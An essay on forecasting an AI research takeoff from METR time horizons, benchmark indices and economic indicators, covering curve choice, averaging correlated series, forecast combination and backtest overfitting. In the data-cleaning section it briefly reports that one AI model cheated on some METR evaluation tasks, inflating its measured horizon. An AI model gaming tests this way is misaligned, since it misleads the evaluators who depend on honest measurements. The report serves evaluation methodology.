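*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* contains an example of a pole that comes from the definition. In its comparison with people, a model's horizon is the task length at which the two success rates are equal. If both follow METR's type of curve, that length is given by

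log t = (α_AI − α_human)/(β_AI − β_human)

where α and β are the constants in METR's curve, with β setting how quickly success falls. When AI's success falls off no faster than people's, the denominator reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. That would be an important milestone, but a model can reach it through a small, steady improvement in β, with no explosion in its abilities.

The same caution applies to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The finding comes from comparing slopes on AECI, which assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress before and after October 2025. METR's alternative estimates vary widely, which shows how much the scale can matter. Revenue in dollars and compute in operations have equal steps, so a forecaster can measure their acceleration directly, but neither measures capability.

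### Evidence that could decide

The shrinking-doubling curve could soon be tested, because it will diverge sharply from a curve with a constant doubling time. Its doubling time falls by 1 − r months every month. With the central inputs from *AI 2027*, it would be 2.6 months in November 2026 and 1.4 months a year later. If the same curve applies to 50% horizons, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 2,350 hours over that year. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach only about 400 hours. METR could distinguish the two results even if its estimates were off by a factor of two, but only if it had enough tasks that take people between two months and more than a year.

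Choosing among accelerating curves will take longer. After two years, the quadratic and the hyperbola in the example still differ by less than a factor of two. Forecasters would have to publish their curves, constants and scales now and leave them unchanged as results arrive. *Position*, a later version of the S-curve paper, calls for more rigorous methods of evaluating AI forecasts, and comparing results with forecasts fixed in advance would be a simple first method.

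To test the scale, researchers could run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and allow for some groups of tasks separating models more sharply than others. Lewis's explanation would gain a lot of support if the 2024 break vanished, and Epoch AI's would if the break remained only in programming and mathematics. An easy first step would be to run more models from before September 2024 on WeirdML, because its short early record is one reason nobody knows whether its trend is really a straight line.

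## A few focused indicators or a broad set

After choosing a curve and a scale, a forecaster has to decide how many series to fit. Some forecasters prefer one or a few that are closely tied to the mechanism of a takeoff, such as time horizons or how much AI helps research. Others want a broad set, because any single series can mislead.

The main argument for a small set of indicators is that it can leave out the less relevant ones. Averaging AI's uplift to research with scores on a general-knowledge test dilutes the better evidence about a feedback loop. Errors are also easier to find in a small set. Critics of METR's trend could work out how far an error in the estimated time humans need for a task would move the date. Pedersen's fit used five series, but one of them set the date, and nobody could have seen that from the result alone.

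Averaging a broad set of indicators partly cancels the distortions that one unusual model, a batch of odd tasks or a change in accounting can cause in a single series. It also reduces the effect of gaming. If a developer trains for one test and so brings that series' date forward by two years, an average of three dates moves by eight months and an average of ten by less than three months.

A broad set also makes it harder to get a preferred date by choosing which series to include. Suppose 20 candidate series give 20 different dates, one for each year from 2027 to 2046. Their average is mid-2036. Someone who wants an early date can average the three earliest and report 2028, but if they must use ten series, the earliest average they can get is mid-2031. Only including all 20 removes this choice completely, and someone still has to decide which series are candidates.

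### How much averaging helps

Suppose that N series each give a date with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ years, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

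Adding series shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the typical error never falls below σ√ρ. The table uses σ = 2 years.

| Number of series | Error if ρ = 0.2 | Error if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 years | 2.00 years |
| 3 | 1.37 years | 1.86 years |
| 10 | 1.06 years | 1.81 years |
| Unlimited | 0.89 years | 1.79 years |

If the series' errors have a correlation of 0.8, going from three series to ten makes the forecast about three weeks more accurate. Three series with nearly unrelated errors give a much better forecast than ten whose errors tend to be in the same direction.

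The correlation ρ is between the errors in the dates, not between the series. Two series can rise together for years and still give wrong dates for unrelated reasons. In AI, though, the largest errors probably come from unforeseen changes of pace, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which make many forecasts too late at once. That suggests a high ρ even among series that look different.

Averaging also does nothing about bias, an error that pushes every date in the set the same way. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Take three focused series with no bias and ρ = 0.8, and ten broad ones with ρ = 0.2 and a shared bias of b years. The broad set wins if

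1.12 + b² < 3.47

which means a bias of less than about 1.5 years. If the three focused series also had a correlation of only 0.2, the limit would fall to about ten months.

Focused series can also be biased. Naam estimates that METR's chart overstates performance on real work 33-fold. At the recent doubling time, an overstatement of that size would make a forecast date 18 months too early. If the focused set has that 1.5-year bias, the broad set could be off by 2.1 years and still do as well. The dispute is therefore partly about which set has the larger bias, which can't be determined by counting series.

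### What economic forecasters found

Economists have debated the same choice for decades, with far more data. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson (2002) argued for using a broad set. A forecaster predicting inflation from the state of the economy can measure that state by unemployment, spare factory capacity or several other indicators, and the forecast depends on the choice. To avoid choosing, Stock and Watson condensed 215 monthly US series into a few indexes, each a weighted sum that captures as much of the series' common movement as possible.

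They then predicted four measures of economic activity and four of prices, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. For each forecast between 1970 and 1998, they used only data from earlier months. One or two indexes were usually enough. In several cases the average squared error was a third lower than that of conventional models, which makes the typical error about 18% smaller.

Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, asked whether all those series were needed. They began by noting that an estimate gets no more precise if a researcher unknowingly includes every series twice, and gets less precise if the new series are much noisier than the old ones. For example, averaging three independent dates with errors of 2 years each gives an error of 1.15 years. Adding three more dates with errors of 4 years each raises the error to 1.29 years.

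They tested this on 147 US series, predicting the same eight measures a year ahead. The table gives the average errors as a fraction of the error from a simple forecast based on each measure's own past, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

| Series behind the indexes | Number | Predicting activity | Predicting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Near-duplicates dropped, with hindsight | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
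| Near-duplicates dropped, with data from the time | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Output, jobs and sales only | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Prices, money and interest rates only | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

Thirty-three series did about as well as 147. The small gain for activity came mostly from hindsight, because it nearly disappeared when the series were chosen using only data available at the time. Boivin and Ng also tried keeping every series but giving less weight to those that overlapped. This beat the unweighted version for about 65% of the 147 series, so dropping series isn't the only way to deal with overlap.

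In the last two rows of the table, the series that seem most relevant to activity were not the most useful for forecasting it. Series on output, jobs and sales added nothing, because each measure's own history already contained most of the information they could provide. Prices and interest rates, which seem less relevant, gave the best forecasts. In AI, a second coding benchmark may likewise add little to METR's time horizons, while data on the supply of chips could add more.

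Choosing series by how well they predict the target works better than choosing those that look relevant. Bai and Ng (2008), in *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, ranked series by how well they predicted US inflation before building any indexes. In their 2006 draft, which used 132 series, indexes built from 30 selected predictors, some of them squares of the original series, consistently gave the most accurate forecasts six months or more ahead.

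The best predictors of inflation depended on how far ahead the forecast was. Interest rates were the main predictors one month ahead. When Bai and Ng tested the predictors one at a time for a year ahead, interest rates ranked below fiftieth, and the money supply, housing and employment were the main predictors instead. Similarly, an AI indicator that predicts the next six months well could be a poor guide to a threshold three years away.

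AI forecasters can't simply copy this method. Bai and Ng had 528 months of inflation data, enough to make about 400 test forecasts at each forecast horizon. No AI takeoff has happened yet, so there is no outcome to rank the predictors against. Bai and Ng could use the data to choose the relevant series, but AI forecasters have to rely on judgment.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A compromise would be to keep a broad set and give the better series more weight. Economists have tried this too, with disappointing results. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a 2004 comparison by Stock and Watson, in which the best schemes often adjusted their weights to the data only a little or not at all. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

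Equal weights often beat estimated ones, and most explanations point to the difficulty of estimating weights, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research. Suppose one series gives dates with an error of 2 years and another with an error of 2.5, and the errors are independent. Equal weights give an error of 1.60 years. The ideal weights, 61% and 39%, reduce it to 1.56, a gain of about two weeks. But if a forecaster gives the first series 90% of the weight based on a short record, the error rises to 1.82 years. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) lists other explanations, including that ideal and equal weights may perform about equally well.

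AI forecasters have short records, so they have good reason to distrust finely tuned weights. But the result doesn't justify averaging everything. The economists combined forecasts of one quantity at one date, such as next year's inflation. Two AI series with different thresholds may forecast different events, and equal averaging has no similar track record in that case.

### Whether agreement counts as corroboration

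Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on any single metric. Expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and the team considers this agreement stronger evidence because the methods are independent. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year.

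The methods may not be very independent, because people who answer surveys or bet in prediction markets can see the same charts and read the same forecasts. One surprising model can therefore move all of the methods together. The RAND team's figures also show that the methods agree more on direction than on dates. The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after the other milestone.

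The overlap is easier to trace in the capability series. The ECI and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models from the same few companies, include programming tasks and rely on the same type of S-curve. Their shared acceleration in 2024 could therefore be the measurement error that Lewis suspects. But reasoning models would also have sped up both series, so we can't tell from their agreement alone which explanation is right. WeirdML is useful because it is the only one of Epoch AI's four series that didn't speed up.

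Even with a very broad set of indicators, forecasters have to choose what to compare, as the dispute over Claude Mythos on the ECI and AECI showed.

### How many things benchmarks measure

Researchers have tried to measure the overlap among benchmarks with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, ten benchmarks are close to ten measurements of the same series.

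A single factor usually explains most of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in a different collection of results, although a statistical test detected up to three factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 65.6%.

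If one factor explains 75% of the variance in every benchmark and the rest is unrelated, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.75. If the errors in their dates were equally correlated, the formula for the variance of an average implies that ten benchmarks would give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Correlated scores don't prove that the errors are correlated, but a forecaster who counts ten benchmarks as ten pieces of evidence needs to show that the errors are independent.

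Some of the correlation comes from the passage of time, since later models tend to score higher than early ones on every benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore split the models by period. One factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If models have become more specialised, a single index loses more information than it used to, and separate series for different skills are more useful. But the two groups contained only eight and four models, and Krakauer presents the result as provisional.

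The choice of tests also matters. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models from 23 families cognitive tasks of the kind psychologists use on people. The main component explained only 39% of the variance, and the analysis retained two dimensions. The strong common factor may therefore partly reflect the field's choice of benchmarks.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most detailed study, compared six possible structures for benchmark results, using more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. One general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out results best overall. Adding benchmarks to an index therefore helps by averaging out what is peculiar to each. Adding more questions from the same benchmark helps less, because some questions remained related in ways that none of the structures explained.

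Many entries on that leaderboard were also modified versions of a few base models, so the 4,000 models supply much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would. Leading models have a milder form of the same problem because they come in families from a few companies.

None of these studies tests whether the common factor predicts AI's ability to do research. Even a broad index that measures general test performance almost perfectly could give a biased takeoff date if judgment about which research to pursue improves more slowly than test scores.

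### Nordhaus's economic tests

Breadth can also mean looking beyond AI benchmarks. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) applied a set of tests to the whole US economy. He worked from a growth model in which computers and software can replace labour. If they replace it easily enough, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth keeps speeding up because machines help make more machines. Nordhaus used growth of 20% a year as the threshold for a singularity.

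The model predicts several changes that should be visible beforehand. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum discussion, summarises six of the tests.

| Indicator | What should happen before a singularity | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by about 0.5 points a year |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | Fell fairly slowly, except for computers |
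| Capital relative to output | Rises quickly | Fell slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowed |

Four of the six tests failed. The indicators in the other two moved toward a singularity, but so slowly that extending their trends put it about a century away or more. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at around the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If that share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80% in about 2100.

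The tests have an advantage over a collection of benchmarks because a stated theory links each one to the event, so a failed test counts against something specific. However, any mistakes in the theory carry over to the tests. One commenter in the forum discussion took the tests as some evidence against an early singularity, and on economic arguments alone would probably have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. But the commenter also objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and rest on strong assumptions about technological change. The dates are also inconsistent with the theory, because they are calculated from steady rates of increase and the theory predicts acceleration.

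Economic indicators respond only after companies have widely adopted a technology, so they are heavily biased towards late dates when used to forecast a takeoff inside AI laboratories. They are much better suited to forecasting rapid economic growth. Averaging a date of 2027 for a research takeoff with a date of 2100 for an economic singularity would give 2063 or 2064, which there is no reason to expect for either event.

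### What would settle the choice

Since there are no past takeoffs to test on, forecasters can compare small and broad sets of indicators on smaller events, such as the first time a model completes half of all 40-hour tasks or a developer's research runs at twice its earlier pace. For each event, they could fit each series using only data from at least a year earlier and record the error in its predicted date. With enough of these errors, they could estimate σ, ρ and the bias, then use the formula to find which set has the smaller error.

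Estimating the correlation between the errors of two series precisely would take many events. With 20 events and an estimated correlation of 0.5, the 95% range would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, which covers most of the distance between the favourable and unfavourable cases above. Forecasters would learn even less from 20 events in the same 18 months, because a single surprise could have affected all of them.

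The bias is harder to measure, because it depends on how well each series tracks AI's effect on research. METR has assessed that effect in depth only once, at one company. If METR or others repeated the assessment at several developers every few months, forecasters would have a series to predict, like the economists' inflation series. They could then check whether a broad set of indicators predicts the next assessment better than uplift and time horizons alone.

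## What a forecast from several series must do

Readers can't tell from a takeoff date and its error range alone whether the forecaster checked the steps behind them. The steps matter because each prevents a particular error.

A made-up example shows where errors enter a forecast from several series. Series A, a running total of AI research papers, gives a takeoff date of 2028 ± 0.5 years. Series B, a time horizon, gives 2030 ± 1.5, and series C, labour uplift from staff surveys, gives 2034 ± 4. The ± figures are one standard deviation.

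### Before fitting a curve

The forecaster should first write down the event and the level in each series that represents it. Otherwise the three dates may be for three different events, and their average would not be a forecast of any of them. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo complains that people talk past each other by using abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff". In the example, a checkable event would be METR reporting that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at some developer.

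Next, the forecaster should choose the series and give a reason for each before seeing any dates, because it is easy to find a reason to drop a series once its date looks inconvenient. The forecaster should also write down the rule for revising the forecast. In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) criticises Cotra's 2022 biological-anchors update because Cotra chose the new weights after seeing what had happened since the original forecast.

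The data can change as well. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and he and his colleagues list METR's switch to a new set of tasks among the reasons. If forecasters keep a dated copy of their data, others can tell new evidence from revisions of old evidence.

### Cleaning the data

Saturation makes steady progress look like a slowdown. Epoch AI adjusts WeirdML scores by subtracting the score expected from guessing, then dividing by the gap between that score and the highest attainable one. If guessing earns 25% and faulty questions cap the score at 95%, a raw score of 88% becomes 63/70, or 90%.

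If a test is too easy to measure a model's full ability, rescaling the score can't recover what the test missed. The fit should therefore treat a score at the top of the test's range as a lower bound. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Treating 16 hours as an exact value could flatten the fitted trend.

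The uncertainty in a forecast date should include measurement error. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human working times, the confidence intervals of the time horizons widened by 14%. Scoring rules can matter far more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace, so forecasters need to decide in advance how to score cheating.

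Many charts show only record-setting models, which favours lucky measurements. Metavert gives a horizon of 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, and 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, released in March. A chart of records leaves out the last two, even though the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours and part of its lead could be luck.

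If the typical error is half a doubling, the best of four equally capable models will look about half a doubling too good, and the best of twelve about 0.8 of a doubling. A rising number of releases each year would therefore make the trend look steeper than it is. Fitting a trend to all major releases, as well as to the record-setters, helps to expose this. But METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

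### Testing the curves

The forecaster should compare all the curves with one error measure on one scale. A mismatch in these made a hyperbola look better than an exponential in the forum post on time horizons. The comparison should use later data that wasn't used to fit the curves, and include a plain exponential as the baseline.

The forecaster also has to decide beforehand how far ahead to test. Epoch AI measured errors at five distances, from the next release to twelve months, but chose six months as its main test in advance. Otherwise, a forecaster could highlight whichever distance made a favourite curve look best. Even an honest six-month test gives little evidence about a date four years away, so the error range should grow with distance.

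Refitting the curves without the early or recent years shows how much the date depends on those years. In January 2026, METR (2026) fitted the same type of curve to its data for the whole period, for models since 2023 and for models since 2024, and got a different doubling time for each. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025, these doubling times imply horizons of 22, 45 and 122 hours at the end of 2026.

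### Combining the dates

A common way to combine estimates is to weight each one by its precision, 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. In the example, the weights are 4, 0.44 and 0.06:

(4 × 2028 + 0.44 × 2030 + 0.06 × 2034)/4.5 = 2028.3

The paper count gets 89% of the weight and uplift gets 1.4%. Weighting all the series equally gives a date of 2030.7. Leaving out each series in turn shows which one determines the forecast date.

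| Weights | All three | Without A (papers) | Without B (time horizon) | Without C (uplift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By precision | 2028.3 | 2030.5 | 2028.1 | 2028.2 |
| By precision, with 2 years of extra error | 2029.4 | 2031.0 | 2029.1 | 2028.8 |
| Equal | 2030.7 | 2032.0 | 2031.0 | 2029.0 |

The precision-weighted date effectively comes from one series, the paper count. Dropping that series moves the date by more than two years, over four times the date's stated error of 0.47 years.

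A small fitting error shows only that the points lie close to the curve, not that the series is relevant. A running total is smooth because each month's ups and downs are small compared with everything already counted, and this holds even if the things counted have nothing to do with AI. Uplift is noisy because it is hard to measure. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog notes that reported speed-ups from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Yet uplift is the only one of the three series that measures the feedback loop.

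The forecaster therefore needs a second error term for the link between each series and takeoff. If that term is two years and the two errors are independent, A's total error is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 years. Doing the same for B and C gives the middle row of the table. The term should probably be much larger for a paper count than for uplift. With six years for A, two for B and one for C, the date is 2030.7. These values are judgments, but a forecaster who leaves the term out is assuming that it is zero for every series.

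The forecaster should test whether the series share a date before imposing one. A simple test is to divide each date's distance from the precision-weighted average by that date's σ, then add up the squares of the three results. The total here is 3.7. If the series shared a date and had independent errors, a total at least that large would occur 16% of the time, so the test doesn't rule out a common date. This is mainly because C is so uncertain. If C were 2034 ± 2, the probability would be below 1%, and the forecaster should then report separate dates or look for the reason the series disagree.

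Correlation can make precision weights behave strangely. If a forecaster combines only A and B, the best weight for B is proportional to

σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B = 0.25 − 0.75ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Above a correlation of one third, B's weight is negative and the combined date is earlier than both 2028 and 2030. That is correct if the forecaster knows the errors exactly, but a small mistake in σ or ρ could produce the same result. Equal weights avoid the problem, though the range still has to allow for correlation. With all three series, the error is 1.4 years if their errors are independent and 1.9 if every correlation is 0.8.

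An average also hides disagreement among the series, so the forecaster should publish a full distribution. One option is to give each series a one-in-three chance of being the right guide. This puts the median in mid-2029 and the chance of takeoff before 2029 at 45%, compared with 94% in the precision-weighted forecast.

Publishing probabilities lets others score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If takeoff hasn't begun by the start of 2029, the precision-weighted forecast scores 0.88 and the mixture 0.20. If it has, they score 0.004 and 0.31.

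### How recent forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, Cotra no longer found 24 hours very plausible and guessed over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). The table compares these and other forecasts with the working week of about 40 hours in METR's November update.

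| Forecast for the end of 2026 | When made | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, median implied by a poll | Late 2025 | Just over 20 | 1.0 too low |
| Long-run trend | January 2026 | About 20 | 1.0 too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 | 0.7 too low |
| Trend since 2023 | January 2026 | 45 | 0.2 too high |
| Trend since 2024 | January 2026 | 122 | 1.6 too high |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 | At least 1.3 too high |

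The January forecast, which looked far too low in March, was closer than the guess that replaced it. At the recent pace, going from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months, and less than one month of the year remains. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's 100 hours referred to tasks like METR's old ones, and the November set is more open-ended. Still, the result is at the edge of Cotra's original range, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect such results fairly often.

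The METR staff in the poll gave a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32. If 40 hours is right, their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.50 (lower is better). Answering 50% would score 0.25 on each question. Another informal poll, on Twitter, put Opus 4.6 at 7.9 hours shortly before METR measured it. That is 0.6 doublings below METR's estimate but within its interval, so the measurement is too imprecise to show that the crowd was wrong.

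The more dramatic forecasts of capability for 2025 were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from o3's 92 minutes in April gives 2 hours 13 minutes. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by the end of August. A reply in tdo's thread put the actual figure at 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out.

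Cotra's entries in a 2025 forecasting survey run by Sage were also too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after Cotra's forecast. Cotra's revenue forecast for the leading companies was much too low, at about $17 billion a year when the result was $30.5 billion. The starting figure may explain part of the miss. Sage used $4.5 billion, but a friend of Cotra's estimated $6.4 billion, and the same growth from that figure would have given $24 billion.

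Forecasts without a stated method are harder to learn from. A writer for The Argument who reviewed 2025 predictions about AI was struck by how badly "predictions-from-vibes" had done.

Plain extrapolation therefore did well against the faster forecasts for 2025, but extrapolating the long-run trend gave a forecast that was too slow for 2026. The trend since 2023 was almost exactly right, but nobody could have known in January that it would beat the other two. The AI Futures Project's surprise at METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a detailed model doesn't remove the risk of a wrong forecast. These few forecasts can't establish which method is best, especially since many of them are about the same time-horizon series.

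### Many tries on a short record

Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, argues that AI forecasters are repeating a mistake that people in finance have learned to catch. Someone who tests 200 trading strategies on the same past prices and reports only the best will have an impressive record even if none of the strategies works.

Investors often rate a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that extra return. A useless strategy has a true ratio of 0, but an annual ratio estimated from one year of data has a typical error of about 1. The best of 200 independent useless strategies will show a ratio of about 2.7, which would be outstanding if it were real. With ten years of data, the figure falls to about 0.9.

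The same problem affects academic finance. *Backtesting and Validation* cites a 2016 finding by Harvey, Liu and Zhu that the usual threshold for statistical significance is too lenient because researchers have published so many possible explanations of share returns. A useless explanation passes that threshold about one time in 20. If researchers test 20 independent useless explanations, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

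AI forecasters have just as much freedom. Epoch AI compared eight curves on four series, with the data prepared in four ways, which makes 128 combinations. It disclosed its candidates and methods, but a less careful forecaster could publish only the combination that gives the most exciting date.

One remedy from finance is to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting. The analyst divides the record into blocks, picks the strategy that does best on half of them and checks its rank on the other half, then repeats this for every way of splitting the blocks into two halves. The estimate is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the second half. For Saks's own early strategies, it was close to 90%.

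*Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk* explains why holding back different periods in turn is better than holding back only one. If analysts hold back only the newest data, they can't fit the forecasting model to the most relevant part of the record, and if they hold back only the oldest, they test it on the least representative part. But AI series are short and have strong trends, and holding back periods in turn would often mean using later AI models to "predict" earlier ones. Repeated tests that move forward in time, like Epoch AI's, are closer to real forecasting.

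The main reply is that AI trends have held over many doublings. In Nguyen and Fithian's account of METR's data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and leading models now have horizons of about 40 hours. That is a 600-fold rise, or more than nine doublings, while the usual measurement error is about a factor of two. Searching through random noise doesn't produce such a trend. The method of estimating horizons doesn't build in the growth either, because it doesn't use release dates.

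This is a strong reply to the claim that the growth is an illusion, but Saks objects instead to the confidence placed in forecasts well beyond the data. Nine doublings are strong evidence that AI has been improving quickly, but they include only one or two clear changes of pace, so they are a weak test of any curve that predicts the next change.

Saks's attempt to measure the problem suggests that correcting for the number of tries isn't enough. Saks predicted that the correction would widen the error range of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast at least 2.3-fold, but it widened the range only 1.285-fold. The same factor would change series A from ±0.5 to ±0.64 years, much less than the two-year allowance for relevance. Saks acknowledges that the number of tries behind a forecast is rarely known and that the financial formula assumes stable, independent returns, which AI progress doesn't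 provide. The factor is therefore a rough guide, and it doesn't cover the possibility that the series measures the wrong thing.

### A test for 2027

In a good test, forecasters would register their series, curves, weights and probabilities by the start of 2027. Each quarter, an independent scorer would compare their forecasts with simple baselines, such as the ones below.

| Quantity | Level in November 2026 | Baseline for November 2027 |
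|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on METR's new tasks | About 40 hours | About 400 hours, at 3.6 months per doubling |
| Best ECI score | 168 on the trend line | 182 on the same line |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, by METR's method | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | 1.9, no change |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR staff find useful | None | None |

The time horizon and the ECI can show whether familiar trends continue, but the pace of progress is a more direct measure of takeoff. In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Anyone who accepts that extrapolation should assign a high probability to a pace well above 1.9 by mid-2027, and a sceptic should assign a low one. To score these forecasts, METR would need to repeat its assessment and publish enough of the evidence for outsiders to check it.

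The evaluations row is included because weak judgment could hold back research even if coding keeps improving. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A count of useful designs is a crude measure, but METR staff could rate the designs without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

The rules would also have to cover cheating, which would count as failure, and models beyond the range of METR's tasks, whose time horizon would be recorded as "at least" the longest METR can measure. If METR or Epoch AI changed its tasks or benchmarks, the scorer would need results for several models on both the old and new versions.

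One year would give perhaps a dozen useful outcomes. To get more evidence, forecasters could run the same registered procedure on data frozen at the end of 2024 and 2025, though they would know how those years turned out. For each forecast, the scorer should also publish results with each series removed in turn, so readers can see whether the full combination predicts better than its best single series.
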